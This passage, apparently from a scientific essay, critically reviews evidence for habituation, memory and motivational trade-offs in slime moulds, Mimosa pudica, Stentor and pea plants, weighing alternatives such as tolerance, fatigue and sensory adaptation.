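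Boussard, Delescluse and colleagues (2019), in *Memory inception and preservation in slime moulds*, tested whether absorbed sodium could store the memory of habituation. They cut 20 large plasmodia in half and fed one half of each on salted oat jelly for six days and the other half on plain jelly. The salted halves lost their aversion to salt bridges. They also contained about ten times as much sodium as the plain halves, and the more sodium they contained, the less averse they were. After three days back on plain food, they had got rid of most, but not all, of the sodium.

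If trained cells in the fusion experiment also held ten times the normal amount of sodium, a merger of one trained and one untrained cell would hold about five and a half times the normal amount. That might well be enough to remove the aversion. Vogel and Dussutour did not measure sodium, but this calculation shows that the transfer of salt alone could explain the fusion result.

*Physarum* can also dry into a dormant form called a sclerotium and revive when it gets wet. Boussard and colleagues dried trained and untrained cells, stored them for a month, then revived and tested them. Within a day, 94 of 100 trained samples crossed a salt bridge, compared with 54 of 98 untrained ones, while nearly all samples in both groups crossed plain agar. These trained cells had dried on salty paper, so the researchers repeated the training and dried the cells on paper wetted with plain water. The cells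 lost some of their sodium to the paper but kept more than the controls did, and they were still less averse to salt after a month.

In the most direct test, the researchers put salt into untrained cells. They placed a droplet of salt water or distilled water on each cell, gave it two hours to absorb the liquid, then moved it to a salty or plain dish. In the salty dishes, cells that had absorbed salt were as slow to send out a first pseudopod as those that had absorbed only water, but they then spread faster. Boussard and colleagues wrote in their abstract that absorbing salt "elicited habituation", but it did not make cells start sooner, as full training had. Later in the paper, they acknowledged that the stored repellent might not be the only information involved.

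Absorbed salt would act as a simple form of memory. It enters the cell during each crossing and leaks out between crossings, like water in the leaky-bucket model of habituation in *Stentor*. Here, the water level would correspond to a physical quantity, the amount of sodium in the cell.

### Habituation or tolerance?

Quanta Magazine's *Slime Molds Remember — but Do They Learn?* points out that organisms can adapt to changes in their environment without learning. The rival explanation for the *Physarum* results is tolerance, meaning that exposure changes the cell's physiology so that the same amount of repellent disturbs it less. Salt outside a cell draws water out of it and upsets its electrical balance. A cell that already contains more sodium may be less affected in both ways, and so may slow down less.

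Specificity and recovery cannot distinguish habituation from tolerance, because tolerance would produce both. A cell that has adjusted to salt would not necessarily tolerate quinine, and it should become sensitive to salt again once it gets rid of the salt it has absorbed. The studies also used different repellents. Boisseau and colleagues showed specificity for quinine and caffeine but did not measure either substance inside the cells, and the two salt studies did not test trained cells on another repellent. Boussard and colleagues suggested that *Physarum* might store quinine and caffeine too, as some plants do, but had not tested this.

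Some of their own observations favour tolerance. They revived other sclerotia after a year, and about half of the trained samples survived, compared with 16% of the untrained ones. Training apparently changed the cells' resistance to stress as well as their behaviour. The partial effect of the droplets is also consistent with tolerance. Plants and yeast respond to salt by making protective compounds, and if *Physarum* does the same, two hours may not be long enough to make enough of them.

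Two experiments could better distinguish habituation from tolerance. The first would test for dishabituation by checking whether a brief, different stimulus immediately restores the aversion to salt while the cell's sodium stays the same. Tolerance would not easily explain such a recovery. The second would vary the salt concentration during training. Stronger salt should produce tolerance faster because more of it enters the cell, whereas habituation is usually faster with weaker stimuli.

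In all three Toulouse studies, training combined the repellent with food, so the cells might have learned that the repellent leads to food. *Learning in the Single-Cell Organism Physarum polycephalum* (Kippenberger, Pipa and colleagues, 2023) describes the salt experiments this way, as cases where a reward reversed the effect of a repellent. The droplets make this less likely to be the whole explanation, since a single dose gave the cells little chance to learn such a link. Training some cells on repellent bridges with no food at the end would test it properly.

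Tolerance explains the salt results at least as well as learning does. The question is more open for quinine and caffeine, because nobody in these studies measured what the cells had absorbed. The behaviour can still fairly be called habituation in the sense that the response declines and recovers, the two hallmarks that Smart and colleagues regard as necessary, but a cell can meet both criteria by absorbing salt and then losing it.

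### A partial replication and a model

These three studies all came from the same laboratory. In *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network in plasmodium*, Yoneoka and Takamatsu (2023) repeated the quinine training at Waseda University in Tokyo, with a weaker dose of 0.5 mM and less nutritious food. In a typical series, crossing times with quinine were 285, 280, 210 and 150 minutes on four successive days, while control times stayed between 80 and 120 minutes. Across the whole experiment, the cells on quinine spread over a significantly larger area of the bridge as training went on, as the Toulouse cells had.

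Cells on quinine sped up slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount, and the controls slowed down. Yoneoka and Takamatsu therefore divided each speed by the average speed of that day's controls, and this ratio rose significantly. This is a reasonable way to correct for differences between days, but part of the rise comes from the controls slowing down. If a cell on quinine kept moving at 4 mm an hour while the controls slowed from 10 to 8, its ratio would rise from 0.4 to 0.5 although its behaviour had not changed. The study is best read as an independent replication of the change in spreading, with weaker support for the change in speed.

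Yoneoka and Takamatsu also found that the veins of trained cells changed from a branching tree to a mesh. On day 5, they cut the network of some trained cells and let it heal, and turned the discs carrying other cells by 90 or 180 degrees. Both treatments made the cells slower on quinine and reduced the area they covered, while cutting had little effect on the controls. Turning a disc removes no quinine from the cell, so stored quinine is unlikely to fully explain the habituation. Yoneoka and Takamatsu suspected that a mesh helps the cell cross by pumping its contents faster, but they found no direct evidence for this.

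In 2026, Nishi and colleagues showed that a decline and a recovery could also arise without stored repellent or altered receptors. *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba* divides the plasmodium into a front and a rear, each with its own internal pressure:

speed = γ × (rear pressure − front pressure)

Here γ is a constant. The pressure at each end depends on the amount of a chemical that makes the cell contract, and the chemical diffuses between the two ends. On quinine, the front makes much more of this chemical, so its pressure rises and the cell slows down. The front also breaks the chemical down faster.

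The first crossing leaves the whole cell with more of the chemical. This has almost no effect on plain agar, because both pressures have risen by nearly the same amount and the difference between them barely changes. On the next quinine bridge, the front loses more of the chemical than it did the first time, because it starts with more and breaks down a fixed fraction each hour. Its pressure therefore rises less, and the cell slows less. With the values that Nishi and colleagues fitted to the Toulouse data, the extra chemical halves about every 31 hours without quinine, so two days on plain agar remove about two-thirds of it.

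The model reproduces the decline, the recovery and the normal speed of trained cells on plain agar, but it does not explain why habituation is specific to one substance. If caffeine acted on the same chemical as quinine, training on one should reduce the response to the other, and Boisseau and colleagues found that it did not. The model shows that a difference between the two ends of a cell could be enough for habituation, but it was fitted to existing measurements, and nobody has identified the chemical.

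### Avoiding a repellent and feeling pain

These experiments look more like research on pain than the *Stentor* experiments do, because the taps used on *Stentor* were harmless. *Physarum* normally avoids quinine, caffeine and salt, and caffeine at 5 to 15 mM can damage the cell. A plasmodium that crosses one of these substances to reach food resembles an animal that tolerates something unpleasant to get what it wants.

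The resemblance depends partly on the word "aversive", but the researchers measured only time, speed, area, shape and sodium content. Quinine slows the flow of fluid inside a plasmodium, so some of the delay on the bridge may be a direct effect of the drug rather than avoidance.

A choice between two routes is better evidence of avoidance. Kippenberger and colleagues offered *Physarum* a fork with the anaesthetic propofol, carried in oil, in one arm and the oil alone in the other. In 30 trials, it chose the arm with oil alone 75% of the time. The researchers preferred to call propofol a repellent rather than say that *Physarum* dislikes it, and they did not know whether the oil was attractive in itself. They also reported that the cells did not habituate to food soaked in propofol, but they had designed that experiment to test memory for a route through a maze. Even a clear preference for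 the arm without propofol would show only that the cell detects propofol and moves away from it.

The bridge experiments also do not show a motivational trade-off. Other researchers have tested how *Physarum* weighs food against light, but the Toulouse group did not vary the reward to see whether cells would cross a stronger repellent for better food. Boussard and colleagues noticed that untrained cells revived from dormancy were less averse to salt than well-fed cells, and suggested that hunger might have made them more willing to cross. But the revived cells had also spent a week drying and a month in storage, so the comparison cannot show that hunger was the cause.

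## The dispute over habituation in Mimosa

*Mimosa pudica*, which folds its leaves when shaken, is useful for testing whether plants habituate because a knock adds no substance to the plant that could make it tolerate the next one. A slime mould, by contrast, may stop avoiding salt because it has absorbed some. If *Mimosa* stops folding its leaves, the main explanations other than habituation are fatigue and dulled sensors, as they were for *Stentor*. In the best-known experiment, from 2014, researchers tried to rule out both with five seconds of shaking, and critics dispute whether they succeeded.

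### How the leaf folds

Hagihara and Toyota (2020), in *Mechanical Signaling in the Sensitive Plant Mimosa pudica L*, propose the following sequence for how a touch makes the leaf's joints bend:

1. Sensor cells on the joint produce a receptor potential, as *Stentor* does when tapped.
2. An action potential follows in the motor cells, and calcium probably flows into them.
3. Potassium and chloride ions leave the motor cells, and water follows them out.
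4. The cells on one side of the joint lose their internal pressure, and the joint bends.

To reopen the leaf, the motor cells pump the ions back in, which uses energy, and water returns.

If a leaf does not respond to a knock, any of these steps could have failed. Sensory adaptation would affect the sensor cells, whereas fatigue would mean that the motor cells had not yet taken back enough ions.

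### Early reports of a weakening response

Observers noticed long ago that repeated touching weakens the response. Gustav Fechner described this in a book that presented plants as sentient beings, according to the modern commentary *G. T. Fechner (1848)*. Pfeffer reported a decline in *Mimosa*'s response in 1873, and Bose later confirmed it with an automated apparatus, as *Learning in Plants* (Abramson and Chicas-Mosier, 2016) recounts.

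In a later experiment, psychologists let drops of water fall on a leaflet until it stopped folding. It folded again when they touched it with a finger. Abramson and Chicas-Mosier take this as evidence against fatigue. It is weaker evidence against sensory adaptation, because a finger may press harder than a drop of water.

Applewhite (1972) worked with detached leaflets in water and found that they took longer to habituate when the stimuli were further apart. He also tested for dishabituation but could not demonstrate it.

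### The drop experiment

Gagliano, Renton and colleagues (2014), in *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower*, used a more controlled stimulus. They placed each potted plant in a container that fell 15 cm along a steel rail onto foam shaped to stop it bouncing. One fall was enough to close all the leaves.

A closed leaf photosynthesises up to 40% more slowly, so the researchers expected plants in dim light to learn faster to ignore harmless falls. They kept half the plants in dim light and the other half in light about two and a half times as bright.

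The main experiment used 56 untrained plants, 28 in each light. The researchers dropped each plant 420 times in one day, in seven series of 60 drops spaced five or ten seconds apart. The second series came ten minutes after the first, and the next four followed at one, two, four and six hours. The researchers then shook each plant at 250 revolutions per minute for five seconds and gave the last series ten minutes later.

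An observer used callipers to measure the tip-to-tip breadth of three leaves per plant before and after each series. The score was the breadth after the series as a percentage of the breadth before it, so 100% meant the leaves had fully reopened.

The leaves began to reopen after the first four to six drops. With more training, they were completely open by the end of a series and eventually stopped closing at all. Plants in dim light reopened faster and more fully (P < 0.0001). In a separate test, 16 plants received one drop in the morning and another eight hours later. Their response did not change significantly, so a single drop was not enough training.

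The shake made the trained plants' leaves close about as far as an untrained plant's leaves close after a single drop. After the last series of drops, the trained plants' leaves were open again.

These results bear on three separate claims: that the response declines, that the decline is habituation, and that the plant remembers its training for a month. The decline is well supported. In *The transcriptional mechanism behind Mimosa pudica leaf folding* (2025), Buti, Checcucci and colleagues repeated the drops until the leaves stopped moving, after about ten minutes. *Memory and habituation to harmful and non-harmful stimuli in a field population* (2021) reports a decline in wild plants in Costa Rica after very light touches.

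But repetition does not always weaken the response. *Vegetal memory through the lens of transcriptomic changes* describes a 2017 study by Reed-Guy and colleagues in which closure time sometimes rose over repeated trials, a possible sign of sensitisation.

### Is the decline habituation?

Biegler argued in a commentary, *Insufficient evidence for habituation in Mimosa pudica*, that the 2014 study had not established habituation. Gagliano, Abramson and Depczynski replied in *Plants learn and remember* (2017). By their account, he objected that the study had omitted several of the listed hallmarks of habituation and included tests that were not on the list, and he suspected that the plants were exhausted.

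Gagliano and colleagues answered the criticism about missing hallmarks by saying that they had never set out to test the whole list. They were asking how light affects learning, and earlier studies of *Mimosa* had examined several of the other hallmarks. This is fair, since an organism can habituate without showing them all. But some of the missing tests would have helped to distinguish habituation from other explanations. The 2014 study used only one drop height, so it cannot show whether the response declines more slowly with harder knocks, as it does with stronger taps in *Stentor*. It compared only two intervals between drops, and the interval made a difference only in dim light.

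Abramson had called for more evidence the year before he co-wrote the reply. He and Chicas-Mosier wrote that it would be difficult to distinguish sensory adaptation from habituation in *Mimosa* until experiments covered a wide range of intervals.

The reply is stronger on whether exhaustion explains the results. Each plant had fallen 360 times before it was shaken, yet all the leaves folded completely. The leaves had also been open just before the shake, which suggests that the motor cells had taken back their water. According to Gagliano and colleagues, Biegler acknowledged that fatigue does not easily explain some of the results.

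Two recent studies have nevertheless revived the idea of fatigue. *Mechanisms and Plasticity in Leaves and Leaflets in a Creeping Legume*, a 2025 preprint, reports that when the joint between the leaf stalk and the stem was touched repeatedly, the stalk moved most after the first touch and much less from the second onwards. The preprint attributes this to depleted energy and ion channels that are slow to reset, but a decline alone cannot distinguish fatigue from habituation. The 2014 scores also depended mainly on different joints, which fold the leaflets.

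Buti and colleagues found that photosynthesis was less efficient in plants they had dropped. They suggested that a shortage of ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, might limit both photosynthesis and folding. They called this speculative and did not measure ATP. Photosynthesis was also less efficient after a single drop, so the finding does not explain why leaves stop folding only after many drops.

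Sensory adaptation is harder to rule out. In a 2019 paper that made a wider case against plant consciousness, the plant biologist Lincoln Taiz and his colleagues argued that shaking was a stronger stimulus than dropping. If so, even dulled sensors might have detected the shaking. A stronger stimulus might also have overcome partial fatigue, because electrically excitable cells that have just fired often need a stronger stimulus to fire again.

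The published reply to Biegler predates this objection, but the 2014 paper partly answers it. Gagliano and colleagues chose a shake that closed the leaves as effectively as a first drop. This match would be good evidence that the two stimuli were equally strong if both had closed the leaves only partway, but a single drop already closed every leaf, so a much stronger stimulus could have produced the same score.

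Comparing the movements also does not show which stimulus is stronger, because that depends on whether the plant's sensors respond more to sudden force or to repeated movement. A drop gives the plant one sharp jolt, whereas five seconds at 250 revolutions per minute amounts to about 21 turns.

Backyard Brains, which makes educational neuroscience kits, described an informal repeat of the experiment. Its plants responded to shaking much as they did to dropping, and the experimenter suspected that they had habituated to the force rather than to the kind of stimulus. Dulled sensors would produce the same result if the two stimuli were similar in strength. The company reported no statistical tests, so the result is only a reason to run the comparison properly.

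Another problem is that the 2014 paper calls the shaking test a test of dishabituation, when its result is evidence of stimulus specificity. The leaves closed in response to the shake itself, not to a later drop. When the drops resumed, the leaves ended the series about as open as they had been before the shake (P = 0.19 for the difference).

In their reply, Gagliano and colleagues argued that the plants must still have perceived the drops because they "responded again to the vertical drop stimulus". But that response was the habituated one, in which the leaves stay open, and a plant that could no longer detect the drops would also have kept its leaves open.

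The experiment could also have missed a brief dishabituation. The researchers waited ten minutes after the shake and scored the leaves only after another 60 drops, so a leaf could have folded at the first drop and reopened before they scored it.

Habituation is therefore a reasonable interpretation of the decline, but the 2014 study did not establish it. The leaves closed fully after shaking, which makes complete exhaustion very unlikely, but the sensors may have lost sensitivity.

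### A better test

In a better experiment, researchers would first choose a drop height that closes the leaves of untrained plants only partway, then adjust the shaking to close them by the same amount. They would train half of the plants on drops and half on shaking, then expose all of them to both.

Training some plants on drops and others on shaking helps check whether the two stimuli were matched in strength. If shaking were stronger, plants trained on drops might still respond to shaking, but plants trained on shaking should ignore drops. If each group ignored its own stimulus and responded to the other, neither a difference in strength nor general fatigue could explain the result. Separate sensors for the two movements could still explain it, as separate receptors might explain the results with quinine and caffeine in *Physarum*.

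To test for dishabituation, the researchers would train plants on drops, shake them, let the leaves reopen and then record the response to a single drop. A second trained group would rest for the same time without being shaken, because rest alone can restore the response. The researchers would also shake an untrained third group and then drop it once, to check whether shaking makes plants more responsive regardless of training.

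Someone who does not know how each plant was treated should score the leaves from video. The methods section of the 2014 paper does not mention blind scoring, and callipers are awkward for measuring leaves that fold when touched. A laboratory with no link to the original team should repeat the experiment. Abramson and Chicas-Mosier called such a repeat "critical" in 2016, partly because other reports of learning in *Mimosa* had failed to replicate.

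Recent studies meet only parts of this standard. Buti and colleagues used the same drop procedure, but one of the team, Stefano Mancuso, also co-wrote the 2014 paper. They gave three groups of plants no drops, one drop or many, and did not test a second kind of stimulus.

In the Costa Rican field study, wild plants habituated to light touches but not to simulated leaf damage, and *Memory and habituation to harmful and non-harmful stimuli in a field population* concludes that they can tell harmful stimuli from harmless ones. But the two stimuli were not matched in strength. Wounding also triggers a different electrical signal from touch, one that Hagihara and Toyota link to chemicals moving through the plant's water vessels. A plant could therefore keep responding to damage without having learned that touch is harmless.

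*Habituation formation induced by repeated cold stimulation in Mimosa pudica* (Oh, 2026), a conference poster from Yonsei University in South Korea, adds electrical recordings. It reports that with repeated cold water on one spot, the action potentials and the folding gradually weakened, and both had disappeared by about the tenth application. A mechanical stimulus then produced an action potential and made the leaflets fold.

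The electrical signal faded along with the movement, so tired motor cells are unlikely to be the whole explanation. But cold and touch may act on different sensors, so a loss of sensitivity only to cold would give the same result. The poster's abstract gives no sample sizes and does not report whether cold triggered a response again after the touch, which a test of dishabituation must check.

### Does the plant remember for a month?

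Gagliano and colleagues also retested trained plants after six days, with one series of 60 drops. The plants in dim light scored the same as at the end of their training, while the score of those in bright light had fallen by 23%. The researchers acknowledged that the plants might have forgotten their training and quickly habituated again, because the leaves were scored only at the end of the series.

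They offered one observation in favour of memory. Some plants did not close fully when the drops resumed, and the others reopened after two or three drops instead of four to six. This is the most relevant evidence in the retest because it concerns what the plants did at the start. However, they did not report how many plants behaved in each way.

For the longer test, the researchers moved 13 plants from dim to bright light and 13 from bright to dim. They left the plants undisturbed for 28 days, then repeated the full training. The paper first describes all 26 as trained, but then lists five controls in each group, which would leave eight trained plants in each.

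After the month, the plants that had been moved into bright light scored about the same in their first series as they had at the end of their original training (P = 0.16 for the difference). But their score also did not differ significantly from their score in their very first series, when they had no training to remember (P = 0.51), so they could have forgotten everything.

The plants that had moved into dim light scored higher than they ever had. The move alone could explain this, without any improvement in learning, because the original experiment had already found that leaves reopen more fully in dim light. The researchers gave their controls only a single drop, so they could not separate memory from the effects of light and age. To do that, they needed untrained plants of the same age that received their first full series of drops after a month in the new light.

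Gagliano and colleagues argued that quick relearning could not explain the results, because the responses after a month were larger and varied less from plant to plant. But plants might also respond more strongly and uniformly once they are older or have settled into new conditions.

The evidence for memory over shorter periods is somewhat better. In the Costa Rican study, wild plants habituated faster if they had received the same harmless touches 15 days earlier. This measures the speed of learning, which is more informative than a score at the end of a series, though the study describes the result only as "suggesting possible long-term memory". Oh also reports that, in some cases, the parts of the plant that had received cold water continued to respond more weakly to cold for more than a week. An effect of earlier stimulation that lasts one or two weeks is therefore plausible, whether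 or not it is habituation. The claim that memory lasts a month rests on the 2014 experiment, which did not include the comparison needed to support it.

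## Graded avoidance and motivational trade-offs

When an irritation continues, some organisms respond more drastically instead of habituating. In *Behavior of the Lower Organisms* (1906), the American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described four responses of *Stentor roeseli* to a stream of irritating particles. The cell bends away, then reverses its cilia to push water away from its mouth, then contracts, and finally lets go of its holdfast and swims off.

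This behavior, in which mild responses come first and the cell leaves if they fail, could follow a set order without any weighing of options. This section therefore separates four kinds of avoidance before looking at the evidence.

### Reflex, sequence, choice and trade-off

- **Reflex:** a stimulus produces one kind of response, which may be stronger when the stimulus is stronger.
- **Fixed sequence:** a stimulus that continues or repeats produces several responses in a set order.
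- **Choice among responses:** the organism can respond to the same stimulus in more than one way, and its state or its surroundings affect which response it gives.
- **Trade-off:** the organism accepts or avoids harm according to what it can gain or lose.

In *Are Plants Cognitive*, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo attribute to their opponent Adams the view that plants are no more sophisticated than a garage door with a presence detector. Such a door has only a reflex. A car alarm that chirps at the first knock and sounds the horn at the second has a fixed sequence. A person who takes the stairs or the lift depending on how tired they are is choosing. A person who walks through a storm to a very good restaurant but not to a mediocre one is making a trade-off.

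Reflexes and fixed sequences do not count towards any of the eight criteria. One criterion is a trade-off, which requires an organism to be able to choose among responses. To demonstrate a trade-off, an experimenter has to vary either the harm or the reward while keeping the other the same. Jennings repeated the same irritation, which can reveal a sequence of responses but not a trade-off.

### A failed test on the wrong species

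Jennings used a pipette to direct grains of carmine, a red dye, at the cell's mouth. He left consciousness out of his account because he thought nobody could verify positive or negative claims about it in animals. His results attracted wide interest but later fell into disrepute, largely because of an experiment that Reynierse and Walsh published in 1967.

Reynierse and Walsh were behaviourists, who explained behaviour by an animal's history of stimuli and rewards. According to Dexter and colleagues, the two tried to interpret the sequence as conditioning, a form of associative learning. They paired a needle prod with carmine for each cell. They could not obtain *S. roeseli*, so they used *S. coeruleus*, which quickly swam away whenever the carmine arrived. Reynierse concluded that other researchers could not reproduce the sequence.

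The experiment could not have settled the matter, because a cell that readily swims off has little opportunity to go through the milder responses. Jennings's sequence also does not require the cell to associate two stimuli. Jeremy Gunawardena, a systems biologist at Harvard, noticed the mistake about the species decades later. According to Scientific American, he suggested a replication at laboratory meetings for years before Joseph Dexter, then an undergraduate, and Sudhakaran Prabakaran, a postdoctoral researcher, agreed to try it on nights and weekends without funding. Their *S. roeseli* came from a pond on an English golf course.

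### What the replication found

Carmine rarely had any effect on these cells, so Dexter and colleagues tried other particles and settled on polystyrene beads two thousandths of a millimetre wide, suspended in water with sodium azide, a toxic preservative. They released pulses of beads through a fine glass needle near the cell's mouth and filmed the response.

The researchers saw all four of the behaviours Jennings had described, but only a few cells went through the full sequence in order. One cell contracted at the first pulse, changed the beating of its cilia and contracted several more times after the second, and went through the whole sequence only after the third. Bending and ciliary changes often happened together, so the researchers could not reliably tell which came first and treated them as a single step.

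They then tested whether the behaviours tended to occur in the expected order:

| Pattern | Cells | Z score |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction occurred before detachment | 44 of 44 | 6.6 |
| Bending or ciliary change occurred before detachment | 30 of 44 | 2.4 |
| Bending or ciliary change came before the first contraction | 40 of 44 | 5.4 |

The first two rows cover the 44 cells that detached. The last row covers the cells that showed both kinds of behaviour, which also happened to number 44.

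A Z score measures how far a count lies from what chance would produce, in units of the typical chance variation. For the middle row, suppose that each cell had an even chance of bending or changing its cilia before it detached. The expected count would be 44 ÷ 2 = 22, with a standard deviation of √44 ÷ 2, or about 3.3. The observed count was 30, so

Z = (30 − 22) ÷ 3.3 ≈ 2.4.

A score at least this far from zero would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

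However, an even chance is a questionable baseline. Contraction was so common that 25 of the 26 cells that did not detach also contracted, so we would expect contraction to come before detachment in most cases even without a hierarchy. The score of 6.6 therefore overstates the evidence, although it is still notable that no cell detached without contracting first. The last row is the best evidence for a sequence because it compares the order of two behaviours in cells that showed both.

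Dexter and colleagues were right that Jennings had described a real pattern, but it is better called a strong tendency than a fixed sequence, since 14 of the 44 cells that detached had neither bent nor changed how their cilia beat beforehand.

### The coin toss

After a contraction, a cell either stretches out again or detaches. To see how this depended on earlier contractions, the researchers plotted the share of the 44 cells still attached after each number of contractions. If a cell has the same chance p of detaching after every contraction, the share still attached after k contractions should be

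(1 − p)ᵏ.

The curve that they fitted falls by a factor of e^(−0.689) with each contraction, which is about 0.50. This gives p = 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, the same as a fair coin. The published sequences allow a direct comparison:

| Contractions so far | Cells still attached | Expected with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 44 |
| 1 | 19 | 22 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 |
| 3 | 7 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.4 |
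| 6 | 1 | 0.7 |

Such a process is memoryless. A cell that has already contracted five times is no more likely to detach after its next contraction than a cell that has contracted once. Radioactive decay is also memoryless, since an old atom is no more likely to decay in the next minute than a new one.

Dexter and colleagues wrote that the organism "changes its mind" about how to respond, meaning that it responds differently to similar stimuli. Gunawardena told Science News that a single cell was capable of "fairly sophisticated decision-making". Given the coin-toss result, both descriptions fit the last step less well. Someone who changes their mind about staying in a noisy room usually does so because the noise has gone on too long. But if the cell's chance of leaving stays at one half however often it has contracted, its past contractions don't affect when it leaves.

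Wallace Marshall told Williams, in *Single-Celled Organism Appears to Make Decisions*, that a cell can have several responses and "choose among them in a defined order". But the more strictly the order is defined, the less the cell can choose. The step from contraction to detachment leaves two possibilities open, but if chance alone determines which one occurs, the result is no more a choice than the result of a coin toss.

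The data also do not establish that each cell detaches at random, with an even chance after each contraction. Each cell contributed only one detachment to the curve, so the curve describes the group. If half of the cells always detached after one contraction, a quarter after two, an eighth after three, and so on, the group would produce the same curve even though no cell detached at random. Filming the same cells through several rounds of settling and detaching would help to distinguish the two explanations.

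The figure of one half also depends on which cells the curve includes. The researchers fitted it only to cells that detached. The published sequences include another 25 cells that contracted 81 times in total without detaching during recording. If those contractions are included, cells detached after 44 of 174 contractions, or about one in four. This figure is also rough, because some of those cells might have detached later and one of them contracted 20 times after a single pulse. The process could still be memoryless, with the same chance of detachment after each contraction, but that chance may not be one half.

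### Could a rising dose explain the sequence?

A cell could produce Jennings's sequence if each response had a different threshold. It might bend when a little irritant reaches it, contract when there is more, and detach when there is more still. The responses would then appear in that order as the irritant built up around the cell. Each would be a reflex, and the cell would need no record of what it had already done. Sensitisation could have a similar effect if each pulse made the cell more responsive to the next.

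The experiment does not rule out this explanation. Dexter and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether a cell was reacting to the arrival of a pulse, to its length or to sodium azide that had accumulated over several pulses. They also gave each cell another pulse when it appeared to have returned to rest, so the amount and timing of the irritant varied between cells.

The coin-toss curve is weak evidence against a rising dose as the cause of detachment. Accumulating azide should make later contractions more likely to end in detachment, but differences between cells could hide that rise. If sensitive cells detached early, the remaining cells would be hardier, and their lower chance of detaching could cancel out the effect of the growing dose.

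The researchers also did not plan a control period without stimulation for each cell. They had some film from before the first pulse, but its length ranged from nothing to about seven minutes. In that film, the four behaviours occurred ten times in 70 opportunities, and nine of the ten were bending or ciliary changes. Cells therefore sometimes bend without being stimulated, and a few of the bends that seemed to begin a sequence may have been spontaneous. Spontaneous bending is probably too rare to account for 40 cells out of 44.

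The researchers also considered whether they had unintentionally cued the cells, as the owner of the horse Clever Hans did when it appeared to do arithmetic. They thought this implausible because the experimenters would have had to learn, without realising it, how to produce the behaviour they were looking for. In one recording, a single pulse reached two cells and both contracted, but only one detached. Cells can therefore respond differently to nearly the same stimulus, though the recording does not show whether the difference came from a decision, chance or how much of the pulse reached each cell.

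A planned replication could use a steady flow of beads without azide, at one of several fixed concentrations. If cells still went from bending to contraction while the concentration stayed constant, a rising dose could not have caused the change.

Dexter and colleagues speculated that the hierarchy evolved because a cell that has found a good place to hunt loses it by detaching. A cell that bends keeps its place, so it makes sense for bending to come first. But this order could have evolved without the cell having any means of comparing what it would lose by each response. To look for a trade-off, experimenters would have to vary the food in the water, which the 2019 experiment did not do, and see whether well-fed cells put up with more irritation before leaving.

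### Food and harmful light in Physarum

Experimenters have done this kind of test with the slime mould *Physarum*. According to *Slime moulds use heuristics based on within patch*, light makes its nuclei degenerate and slows its growth, so feeding in a bright place exposes it to harm.

In *Food quality and the risk of light exposure affect patch‐choice decisions*, Latty and Beekman (2010) gave starved and non-starved plasmodia a choice between two patches of food. When both patches were in the shade, all the plasmodia, starved or not, chose the richer one, however small the difference in quality. The researchers then lit the richer patch and left the poorer one in the shade. The plasmodia chose the lit patch when its food was much better and the shaded patch when the difference was small.

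In the shaded control, where both patches were dark, the plasmodia always found the richer food, so a failure to detect a small difference cannot explain their retreat to the poorer patch. The light must have caused the retreat, and a large enough difference in food reversed its effect. This fits the definition of a motivational trade-off, rather than one stimulus simply blocking the response to another, because *Physarum* accepted or avoided harmful light depending on how much better the food was.

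However, a plasmodium's "choice" is a matter of where most of its body ends up, whereas an animal at a fork has to go one way or the other. According to Discover, a plasmodium typically touches all the available food and then moves towards one source or divides itself among several.

### A sum that makes the same choices

A very simple rule would produce the pattern that Latty and Beekman found. Give each patch a pull, and let the plasmodium move towards the patch with the greater pull:

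pull = attraction of the food − repulsion of the light

Let attraction equal the percentage of oatmeal in the food, and let repulsion be 2 for a lit patch and 0 for a shaded one. The 2 is a guess based on another of Latty and Beekman's tests, which paired 3% oatmeal in the dark with 5% oatmeal in bright light and, according to Discover, had no clear winner. The other pairs in the table are invented.

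| Shaded food | Lit food | Pull of shaded patch | Pull of lit patch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 1 | 3 | Lit patch |
| 3% | 5% | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| 3% | 4% | 3 | 2 | Shaded patch |

When both patches are in the shade, the repulsion is zero, so the rule always selects the one with richer food. When the richer patch is lit, the rule selects it only if its food is better by more than 2 percentage points. The rule therefore reproduces the switch with a single subtraction.

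The plasmodium would not need a separate place to do the subtraction. Suppose food makes the nearest part of the cell pulse more strongly and light makes it pulse more weakly. Fluid would then flow towards the part that pulsed more strongly, and the body would follow. Each part would respond only to its own surroundings, and the whole cell's movement would reflect the balance between their responses.

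This complicates the trade-off criterion, which is meant to indicate a central process that compares harm and reward. The sum puts food and light on one scale, since 2 points of oatmeal cancel out the light, but it does so without a central process or anything that obviously resembles a feeling. Latty and Beekman's choice experiment shows that *Physarum* behaves as if food and light were on one scale, but the experiment alone cannot show what produces that behaviour.

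If each patch attracts *Physarum* with a fixed strength, as in the simplest version of the rule, adding a third patch with worse food should not change its preference between the first two. Latty and Beekman tested this in another study and found that adding an inferior option increased the slime mould's preference for one of the original two. *Physarum* therefore seems to value food partly by comparison with what else is available. The preferences of animals, including humans, often shift in a similar way.

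That rules out each patch exerting a fixed pull, but it does not require the plasmodium to compare the patches centrally. Its parts share one supply of fluid, so what happens at one patch could affect how much fluid reaches the others. The sum of local responses that compete with each other might produce the same shift. Researchers could test this by measuring the flow in each branch while changing the food at only one.

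### Steady and variable soil in pea plants

The best-known experiment on risk in plants, *Pea Plants Show Risk Sensitivity*, used a method in which one plant grows in two pots. Experimenters remove the tip of a seedling's first root so that the seedling develops two equal roots, then plant each root in a separate pot. They can then give the pots different nutrients and weigh the roots at the end.

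An earlier experiment shows that the method can detect responses to changes in nutrient supply over time, as well as to its level. In *The Effects of Nutrient Dynamics on Root Patch Choice*, Shemesh, Arbiv and colleagues (2010) grew 360 pea plants with 15 combinations of nutrient supply. When the supply to both pots was steady, the plants grew more root in the richer one. In another combination, the supply rose every week in one pot and fell in the other. Halfway through, the plants had 27% more root in the improving pot, although the declining pot had supplied more than twice as much nutrient on average up to then.

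In *Pea Plants Show Risk Sensitivity*, Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh (2016) gave both pots the same average concentration of nutrients, but kept the concentration steady in one and varied it in the other. After three months, the researchers weighed the roots in each pot (Taylor, *Evidence of Risk Assessment in Plants Reported*).

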